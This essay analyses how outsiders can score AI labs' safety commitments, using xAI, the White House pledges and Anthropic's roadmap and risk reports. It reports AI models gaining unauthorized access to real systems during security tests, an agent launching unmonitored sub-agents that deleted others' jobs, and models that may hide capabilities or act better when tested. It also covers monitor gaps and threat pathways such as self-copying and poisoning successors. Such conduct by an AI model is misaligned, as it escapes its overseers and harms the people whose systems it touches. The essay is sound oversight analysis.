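xAI published a framework on the first day of the Paris summit, but marked it as a draft. The draft applied only to unspecified future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months, which made the deadline May 10, 2025. It missed that date and published the new framework on August 20, 102 days late.

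In between, on July 9, it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized this. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. No one outside the company could verify this at the time, because xAI did not publish a model card until August 20, six weeks after the release. The Future of Life Institute's list has no papers from xAI, so an analyst who relied on research would have had no evidence to use, though both delays were clear from the dates alone.

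The late documents suggest that xAI meant to keep its promise but carried it out poorly, since a company with no intention of keeping it might never have published them. The framework's content is less reassuring. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4 met this condition with a rate of 43 percent, as did Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, with 49 percent in its reasoning mode.

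## Scoring promises one by one

Comparing dates was enough to show that xAI and Google published safety reports late. Most promises are harder to score, because one sentence often contains several promises and a lab may fulfill some of them out of public view. An analyst can split a promise into indicators, decide in advance what will count as evidence, and score each indicator separately.

### From a promise to indicators

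In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights. The promise included a secure environment for the weights, a "robust insider threat detection program," and access only for staff whose jobs require it. A company could do any one of these without the others, so the promise needs three indicators.

An analyst should first save a dated copy of the promise's exact wording, since labs edit their web pages. The analyst should then split the promise into parts that a lab could keep or break separately, and write down what would count as a yes or a no for each part. If a lab promises a "robust" program, for example, the analyst should choose a test that a stranger could apply, such as whether the lab has described how the program works.

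Before looking at the results, an analyst should also settle which sources count and when the scoring period ends. If a goal was due on April 1 and the lab announces on April 2 that it has finished, one analyst may call that on time and another late. Either rule is defensible, but an analyst who picks the rule after seeing the dates can favor a lab without noticing.

How to score a lab's silence about a promise depends on what it promised. If it promised to publish something and hasn't, it has broken the promise. If it promised something outsiders would notice, such as a free public course, silence is strong evidence that the course doesn't exist. But a lab that protects its weights well has good reasons not to explain how, so silence about security is very weak evidence of a broken promise.

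Allowing "can't tell" as a third answer separates these cases. If a lab is known to have kept *k* of its *n* promises and another *u* are unknown, the share it has kept lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *u*)/*n*. A lab that has kept five of ten promises and broken two, with three unknown, gets a range of 50 to 80 percent. Counting every unknown as a no would give it 50 percent, the same as a lab that had openly broken five.

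### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scores 16 companies on eight commitments. The researchers used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, and answered each one for every company. They accepted only material that a company had released itself by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. A company got a yes if its documents were sufficient evidence, and a no otherwise.

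OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The average was 54 percent in the published paper's abstract and 53.3 percent in its results. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

The results section gives 22.9 percent for weight security, and Palantir's score explains the difference. The full version's table of answers credits Palantir with all three indicators, while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. The companies earned 11 of 48 possible points (23 percent) with Palantir's three and 8 (17 percent) without them.

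These scores mix what a company does with what it discloses. A company that does 90 percent of what it promised and documents 60 percent of that scores 54 percent, the same as a company that does 60 percent and documents 90 percent of it. Only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure, so companies may have kept the others without leaving public evidence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

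The table applies the rule for silence to six of the companies. A missing public report counts as a broken promise, and any other missing item counts as unknown.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Published score | Reporting indicators missed | Possible share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 2 | 83 to 93% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 0 | 80 to 100% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 1 | 77 to 97% |
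| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 2 | 73 to 93% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 2 | 67 to 93% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 6 | 13 to 80% |

Apple scores below OpenAI even on the most generous assumptions, but the order of the top five is uncertain. The upper limits are probably too high, since outsiders would have noticed some of the missing items, such as programs to teach citizens about AI. The lower limits hold only if the companies described themselves truthfully.

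The 17 percent for weight security is the hardest figure to interpret, because companies have the best excuse for not disclosing their security measures. Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but we still don't know how well the silent companies protect their weights.

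Companies could also earn some points by doing very little. Anthropic doesn't make audio or image models, so the researchers gave it all four points for watermarking by default. Leaving out those four indicators would lower Anthropic's score from 80 to 77 percent and Nvidia's from 50 to 42 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. But membership could earn a company points on two indicators about sharing information, which explains up to 7 percentage points of the roughly 33-point gap.

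The scores also depend on how the researchers added up the points. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Giving each commitment equal weight would lower the overall average from 53 to 49 percent and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. The group settled the other 117 answers by discussion and refined its criteria along the way. This made the answers more consistent, but it also means the researchers had seen some of the evidence before they finished writing the criteria.

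The most relevant indicator for reconstructing a lab's strategy is whether the company advances AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies met it, because producing some research or safety tools was enough. OpenAI was one of them, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team that May after giving it far less computing power than promised. The amount of computing power the team received would have been a more informative indicator, but the researchers could not have determined it from OpenAI's own publications.

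### One indicator scored both ways

OpenAI's score on insider threats shows how much a score can depend on the evidence rule. The criterion was whether the company "implements insider threat detection programs" for its models or AI services. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a no and wrote that they had found no evidence, although they cited an article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees.

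An advertisement for a *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* at OpenAI appeared on a job board in August 2024. OpenAI wrote that it was hiring "as a part of our commitment to the White House" and wanted someone to detect insider threats, investigate suspicious activity and oversee controls against data loss. Ten months earlier, in an update for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was "continuing to invest" in safeguards against insider threats to its unreleased model weights.

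The case for a no is that a job advertisement proves only that OpenAI wanted to hire someone, not that it filled the job or that a program was running. The researchers applied the same standard to Meta, which got a no because it stated an intention without showing that it had acted on it.

OpenAI might deserve a yes because it seems to have been describing work already under way. It wanted the new investigator to "develop, maintain, and enhance" its ways of spotting insider threats, and a company can only continue to invest in safeguards it already has. The researchers gave Anthropic a yes because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk program, so they relied on the company's own word there too.

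A "yes" would raise OpenAI's total from 83 to 87 percent and give it full marks for weight security. The researchers would also have to withdraw their statement that only Anthropic had indicated such a program. "Can't tell" fits the evidence best, because both documents suggest a program without describing it. An analyst could settle the question later by looking for the person OpenAI hired.

### Anthropic's dated goals

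Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to score because its goals have dates. The company created the roadmap when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that many of the goals need cooperation between departments, and that it hopes stating them publicly will act as a "forcing function." It can change the goals, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out.

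Anthropic logs each change and keeps the old wording in *Previous goals* (2026). The table covers the seven goals the company had closed by October 19 and counts two security projects separately because they had different deadlines.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome | Who judged it, and what outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two begun, logged April 2 | Anthropic; it named the projects |
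| Report on how long to keep customers' data, as a basis for new goals | April 1, 2026 | High | Report finished March 29, no new goal | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | None given | Logged as met July 8 | Anthropic; anyone can read the proposals |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved," with little work on physical security | Anthropic; the work is internal |
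| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific set of model weights | September 30, 2026 | None given | Achieved | Anthropic; the prototype is internal |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Moderate, high for some parts | Partly met, retired October 19 | Anthropic; system cards and risk reports cover part of it |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Met October 6, 2026 | Anthropic; it plans to publish a post |

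Anthropic says it completed six of the seven goals, or 86 percent. It clearly met the original target dates for three goals and missed them for two. It logged the other two as complete one day and seven days after they were due but did not say when it had finished them, so its on-time score is between 43 and 71 percent.

The goal Anthropic met early was to have an internal method of finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to provide help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and wanted the method to be at least as good as all of them combined. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions that outsiders had also attempted, each against three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two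 days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

That is a strong result for a goal in which Anthropic had only moderate confidence, and it came 12 weeks ahead of schedule. But the original goal also covered chemical weapons, and the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Beating the best human entry also differs slightly from outdoing everyone together, because a hundred weaker entries might include kinds of attack that the system never tried. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall, and outsiders will need the planned post to check that.

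On May 5, ten days before the secure research environment was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline. The company said it had moved people to broader security work, which it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some of its models in isolated ones soon. It had done little on physical security, "in favor of other work." The delay looks like a real change of priorities, and the later work suggests that Anthropic's doubts had eased.

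Anthropic met its data-retention goal as described in detail but not as summarized, so the score depends on which description an analyst uses. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic said it would write a report and set new roadmap goals based on it. In the details, it promised only to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report three days early and announced on May 5 that it would not set a new goal, because a major project was already under way and other internal processes would keep it moving.

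### The alignment goal

"Upholding Claude's Constitution" was the roadmap's only dated goal devoted to alignment. Claude's *constitution* is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, check its training data against the constitution, and assess whether its models follow it. The table divides the goal into five indicators, scored from Anthropic's October 19 account.

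| Indicator | Anthropic's account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public constitution keep up with the version used in training? | It did | Yes, on Anthropic's word |
| Did Anthropic check a representative sample of training data and rewards? | It did at first, then stopped doing so routinely | Partly |
| Did it assess models against the constitution and report the results? | It did, for every model it assessed | Yes |
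| Did interpretability contribute to the assessments? | All recent system cards include such evidence | Yes |
| Did it thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned? | It did some testing, "not as extensively as we had intended" | No |

A single score for the whole goal would have to be no, even though Anthropic did most of what it had promised. The yes for interpretability is generous, because Anthropic had hoped interpretability would reveal things that studying a model's behavior alone could not, and its October account doesn't establish that it did.

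The shortfall in testing matters most. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to be dangerously misaligned, and it had planned to stress-test that argument. One way is to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given hidden flaws, and see whether the company's own assessment catches the flaws. If it misses many of them, a clean result for a real model is not very reassuring. Anthropic ran fewer such tests than it had planned, though it did publish the findings. It had warned in February that its earlier tests were too limited to count as thorough, so it knew this part needed more work.

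Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) indicates how much depends on this kind of evidence. The company concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment it hasn't detected is "very unlikely." One of its four supporting claims draws on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. Anthropic says this experience makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely." More testing could strengthen this claim or reveal a problem with it.

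Anthropic stopped routinely running the check on training data for a different reason. It had run the check on a representative sample and found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught. A recent repeat flagged nothing. Dropping a check that duplicates others can be sensible, but the sample size determines how reassuring the result is, and Anthropic didn't give it in its log. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen items have no problems, the true rate of problems is probably below 3/*n*. After 300 clean items, up to 1 percent of the data could still be faulty, and after 30,000, up to 0.01 percent.

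Even a large sample could miss problems, because Anthropic designed the check to find serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. If Claude has learned a subtly wrong idea of what the constitution requires, it may approve training data that teaches the same mistake.

Anthropic had already changed one part of the goal in July. The February version gave it 90 days to update the public constitution after "relevant internal updates." In the July version, the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, internally or to customers. If staff finished a new constitution on January 1 and first deployed a model trained on it on June 1, the deadline for publishing it would be April 1 under the February version and August 30 under the July version.

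Anthropic called this a clarification. There is a good case for the new rule, since a draft that no deployed model was trained on affects nobody outside the company. But outsiders would see some new versions months later than the February wording implied, and might never see a version that Anthropic tried and abandoned. The change also came 12 weeks before the goal was due and made the promise easier to keep.

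### Two readings of the retirement

The alignment goal was due on October 1. On October 19 Anthropic retired it, saying it wanted more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. Anthropic still plans to keep updating the public constitution under the 90-day rule, but that rule applies only when it deploys a suitable model. After the goal was retired, the roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

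The charitable reading is that the goal had served its purpose. Most of the practices it described were in place, and Anthropic had already been doing similar things in February. A check that finds nothing new takes up staff who could be doing something more useful. The company also volunteered that it had done less testing than intended, which few outsiders would have discovered. Its later decisions fit this reading too. By the end of November it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and other safety work, and had delayed its next model partly to improve alignment.

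The critical reading starts with the timing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic discussed incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Seven weeks later, it retired its only dated alignment goal. It could instead have recorded the unfinished testing as missed and set a new date, as it had done with the secure research environment in May.

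Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, anticipated this kind of problem when the roadmap was new. He wrote that Anthropic could change its plans at any time and would judge the strength of its own safety arguments, so outsiders had to trust it. He also noted that the roadmap contained "public goals" and not commitments, and asked whether Anthropic chose this to avoid violating state laws such as SB 53. Whatever the reason, because these were not commitments, retiring one had few consequences for Anthropic.

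Anthropic's staff transfers show that it was not losing interest in alignment, which supports the charitable reading of its effort. But the evidence supports the critical reading of its roadmap. A public deadline can force a company to act only if missing it is awkward, and Anthropic removed the goal without ever listing it as missed. An analyst could check whether Anthropic follows its period of reflection with a new published alignment goal, including a date and a test for success, by the end of March 2027.

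Anthropic still expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. It describes these audits as one of the goals listed on the page, although that goal is no longer listed.

### What outsiders learn from the change log

Research papers would have revealed little of this. A paper might have described the automated jailbreak system, but none would have covered the postponed security work, the abandoned plan for a data-retention goal, the discontinued check on training data or the change to the 90-day rule.

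The log is also useful because it gives Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic says it put general security improvements ahead of research on isolated networks, and an analyst can test that explanation when the broader security goal comes due in July 2027. In October, Anthropic made that goal more demanding by adding the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms. An analyst who recorded only the goals that became easier would miss this change.

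Verbal confidence ratings are less useful than probabilities for judging a lab's forecasts. Anthropic had "high confidence" in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and only moderate confidence in those that did. Anthropic reported that interpretability became an important part of its assessments, while the broader testing fell short. If it had given probabilities, outsiders could calculate a Brier score and use it to judge how far to trust its next forecast.

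The main weakness is that Anthropic grades itself. Phrases such as "broadly achieved" give it a lot of discretion, and it will have to decide what counts as a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements. It also reported on several goals together on October 19, after it had finished them or their deadlines had passed. For the 18 days after the alignment goal was due, readers could not tell from the log whether Anthropic had met it.

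Anthropic also removes some material from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed or dropped any of that material. Anthropic shares the full version with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. Thousands of people could therefore contradict a badly misleading grade, though few of them would know the details of any one project, and they may not be free to discuss it.

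Some of the most important decisions do not appear in the roadmap. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on November 30, was not a roadmap goal, so Anthropic would get no credit for it in a score based on the roadmap alone. The roadmap's log also omits changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic revised again on May 26 and July 8. The August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes.

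By late November, Anthropic had logged no changes to the roadmap since October 19. Its next deadline is December 15, when it is due to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. It has said the proposal will cover how to fund evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so an analyst can already write one indicator for the date and one for each of the three topics.

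Anthropic has two more goals due on January 1, 2027. One is a system that can investigate suspected cyberattacks with little or no human help, and the other is comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development. A policy framework on the pace of AI development is due on January 15. Anthropic can meet that goal either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to, so an analyst should record which it does.

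## Which disclosures would let outsiders check a lab's plan

Anthropic grades its own progress on its roadmap, and outsiders can check only the few goals that produce public evidence. Publishing more would not necessarily help, because a lab could release thousands of pages of test results that don't show whether it is following its plan.

A disclosure helps outsiders check a lab's plan if it states what the lab intends to do, events could show it to be false, and someone outside the company can find out whether it is true. "We take alignment seriously" meets none of these conditions. "We will spend at least 5 percent of our computing power on alignment next year" meets the first two, but it meets the third only if the lab lets an outsider, such as a regulator or a hired evaluator, inspect its computing records and tell the public what they found.

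### Laws and agreements

The table applies the three tests to six existing sources of information.

| Disclosure | Who provides it, and since when | States intent? | Could be shown false? | Who outside can verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers, since January 2026 | Yes, in the safety framework | Where the framework is specific | The Attorney General; the public, for what must be published |
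| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies, enforced from January 2027 | Yes, in a similar framework | Where the framework is specific | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, since August 2025 | Yes, including forecasts | Partly | The EU's AI Office; the public sees summaries at most |
| White House Accord | Six companies, since September 2026 | Broadly | Yes, for the auditor deadline | Auditors, once appointed |
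| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, since February 2026 | Some planned safeguards | Some claims | Evaluators, for the sections they review |
| Anthropic's public benefit report | Anthropic, yearly from 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Some figures | Few people, for most of it |

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But each company writes its own framework, so it also decides how easily anyone could tell if it violated that framework.

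New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and puts the new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. An office with professional examiners could do more than a prosecutor who acts only after becoming suspicious, though how much more depends on what the office may inspect.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires the most disclosure about intent of the six. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. They must also give their risk staff adequate resources, including computing power. This is close to the information an analyst would need to reconstruct a lab's strategy, but the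 details go to the AI Office. Companies publish only summaries, and only when publication is needed to deal with the risks.

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though the AI Act applies to both. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over twelve months, the maximum would be about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

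Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The companies are therefore choosing auditors before the standards exist. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but what outsiders learn from the appointment, if anything, depends on what the auditor may see and publish.

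Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes the company's progress toward its charter under five headings, the first of which is "the technical problems of AI safety are solved." In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. Some of the report's claims are precise, such as the claim that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. An outsider could check part of that figure against public lists of flaws, but would learn very little from it about how Anthropic will make its next model safe.

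### What companies disclose when nobody makes them

Companies score poorly on two indices of voluntary disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though tougher indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image models, each scored 14. The big American labs scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

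IBM's score shows the limits of this kind of index. IBM doesn't build frontier models, so it gives away less by describing the ones it has. A full account of where a model's training data came from also wouldn't reveal what a company plans to do if the model turns out to be deceptive. And a company that wanted a better score could publish the easiest missing items first and leave the important ones for later.

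The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. The institute collects evidence, partly through a questionnaire to the companies, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. One graded area, existential safety, includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than today's. No company got better than a D in that area. Experts' grades are harder to game than a checklist because a panel can mark down a document that has the right headings but no substance. They are also harder to reproduce, since another panel might grade the same evidence differently.

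### One risk report up close

Anthropic's risk reports go much further than either index requires. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each covers the company's released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the period to July 15. It revealed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

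Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the argument on misalignment in detail. Anthropic sorts misalignment into kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

expected harm = p × h × u

where p is the probability that a model has this kind of misalignment, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. Only catastrophic harm counts, and Anthropic considers eight ways it could come about, such as a model undermining safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company.

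Anthropic supports its estimate with eight claims. Most of the doubts in the table are Mowshowitz's.

| Claim | Main support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | They do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | A model that recognizes a test could hide its ability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known bad behavior was unsystematic or served the task | This may be less reassuring than Anthropic thinks |
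| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | Models may behave better when they suspect a test |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly past experience | The trigger could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it |
| 5. Safeguards will probably stop the harm in claims 2 and 4 | A model would have to plan a lot, and monitors would catch it at least once | Monitors miss some activity |
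| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Largely claim 1 | Misalignment that escaped every test may escape the safeguards too |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | The eight pathways | A real failure might follow none of them |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Poisoning the training data would be difficult | Anthropic has trained on harmful data by accident |

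Anthropic thinks these arguments probably still justify its earlier rating of "very low," but raised the rating to "low," citing recent security incidents. Mowshowitz would lean toward "medium." The labels have no strict definitions, so neither side can show the other to be wrong. If Anthropic had put the chance of such a catastrophe within a year at less than 1 in 10,000, outsiders could have disputed that figure and compared it with the next report's, even though they still couldn't have measured the chance.

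The formula is an accounting identity, as Mowshowitz points out, and its terms are hard to measure. It also makes the claims look more independent than they are. Anthropic acknowledges that several of them would fail if claim 1 did. Suppose the chance of some hidden misalignment (p) is 1 percent and the share of the harm that safeguards would miss (u) is 20 percent, so p × u is 0.2 percent. If models turn out to be better at hiding their reasoning than assumed, tests become less reassuring and monitors catch less, so both p and u rise. If p rises to 5 percent and u to 80 percent, p × u is 4 percent, which is 20 times as high.

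Anthropic's disclosures weaken the evidence for that assumption. Its monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning. Otherwise, a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. Anthropic had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

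The monitoring has gaps. A second filter reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. People then review about 50 cases a week. Some activity goes unmonitored. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only because it deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

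The report's section on weapons describes another long-running failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran these exchanges with outside contractors, without the filters, from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people had this access.

Mowshowitz was alarmed by several of these failures but thought slightly better of Anthropic for disclosing them, because it had no obligation to reveal most of them. This is reasonable if the published failures are typical, but readers can't be sure they are. Mowshowitz infers from Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic included, that the company has for now fully redacted something from its account of the monitoring. The redacted material could be worse than anything in the public version.

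### How the count of incidents changed

Outside scrutiny can add to a company's own account. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered a series of questions, including whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents.

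There was a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious. Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to expose the mistake, without METR having to discover anything itself. The congressman who had asked the right question had no access to those records.

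### METR's disagreement about the pace of research

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, and its most important criticisms concern *automated R&D*, the use of AI to do research that makes AI more capable. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how the exchange with the company had affected the criticism.

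The disagreement over the August report was more specific. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated R&D if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and AI doing the research plausibly has a lot to do with it.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together, these equal a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the year's increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic treats such a year as an early warning of much faster acceleration, not as the catastrophe itself.

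Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. In a test of whether models could diagnose problems that its researchers had already solved, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 percent of the time. The company thinks about 85 percent would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. It also judged that AI had sped up progress, but to less than double the normal rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

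The difference matters because Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. The company's managers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust judge whether the redactions are significant. An evaluator who thinks a model has crossed the threshold can say so in public but can't trigger the review. The Trust can request a full review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, because Anthropic chose to involve it.

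Anthropic's new wording for its thresholds may be better, but it makes the August report harder to compare with the previous one. A lab could solve this by applying both the old and new wording for one reporting period, so readers could see whether any model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

### Effort and computing power by research area

The most useful addition to these reports would be a breakdown, published twice a year, of how much of the lab's research staff and computing power went to interpretability, defenses against misuse, other areas of safety, and making models more capable. If OpenAI had published this, outsiders could have seen within months that the Superalignment team was short of computing power, instead of learning it after people quit.

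The breakdown would also let outsiders correct for unpublished research. An area's publication rate is proportional to its share of published work divided by its share of effort. The invented lab discussed earlier put 50, 30 and 20 percent of its effort into misuse, interpretability and evaluations, and these areas made up 16, 58 and 26 percent of its papers. The ratios are 0.32, 1.93 and 1.3, so the lab was about six times as likely to publish interpretability work as misuse work, and about four times as likely to publish evaluations work as misuse work.

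Labs will answer that such figures are trade secrets. Anthropic says information about computing and training is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. That is a good reason to keep the details of a training run private, but a weaker one for hiding how much computing goes to safety. Anthropic's share filing already revealed that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a quarter. If it also disclosed that 5 percent went to safety, rivals would learn that it had spent about $500 million on safety, but not how it trains its models. A lab that found even this too revealing could publish ranges, such as 2 to 5 percent or 5 to 10 percent.

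A bigger difficulty is that labs could inflate the figure by relabeling other work as safety. OpenAI's pledge to a team working on superintelligence later became a pledge to safety efforts across the whole company, and a lab under pressure to report a high number could include work such as spam filtering. Fixing the definitions before the first report and letting an auditor examine a random sample of projects would help. If 15 of 50 sampled "safety" projects were ordinary product work, the auditor could publish that proportion without naming the projects.

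Competition law is a further concern because rivals that share their spending plans can use them to coordinate. American agencies used to regard some exchanges of price and cost data as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were at least three months old, and the published figures combined at least five companies. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it still indicates which features reduce the risk. A lab that independently publishes last year's shares runs much less risk than one that privately tells its rivals how much it will spend next year.

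### Dated goals with probabilities

A lab that replaced verbal confidence ratings, like those in Anthropic's roadmap, with probabilities would have to be honest to get a good score. If the true chance of meeting a goal is q and the lab states p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. Suppose a lab has a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time. If it says 60 percent, it can expect a score of 0.24. If it boasts of 90 percent, it can expect 0.33, which is worse.

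A lab could still score well by choosing trivial goals, such as giving itself a 99 percent chance of publishing a blog post. To discourage this, the index's publishers could ask outside forecasters for their own probabilities when the lab announces its goals, and give the lab credit only if its forecasts are more accurate. The blog post would earn no credit because the forecasters would be just as confident about it.

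Specific plans also tend to draw more criticism than vague ones. A lab that makes ten promises, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, will break two on average and has only an 11 percent chance of keeping all ten. If the press reports every miss as a betrayal, the lab will look worse than a rival that promised nothing, and it will learn to promise less.

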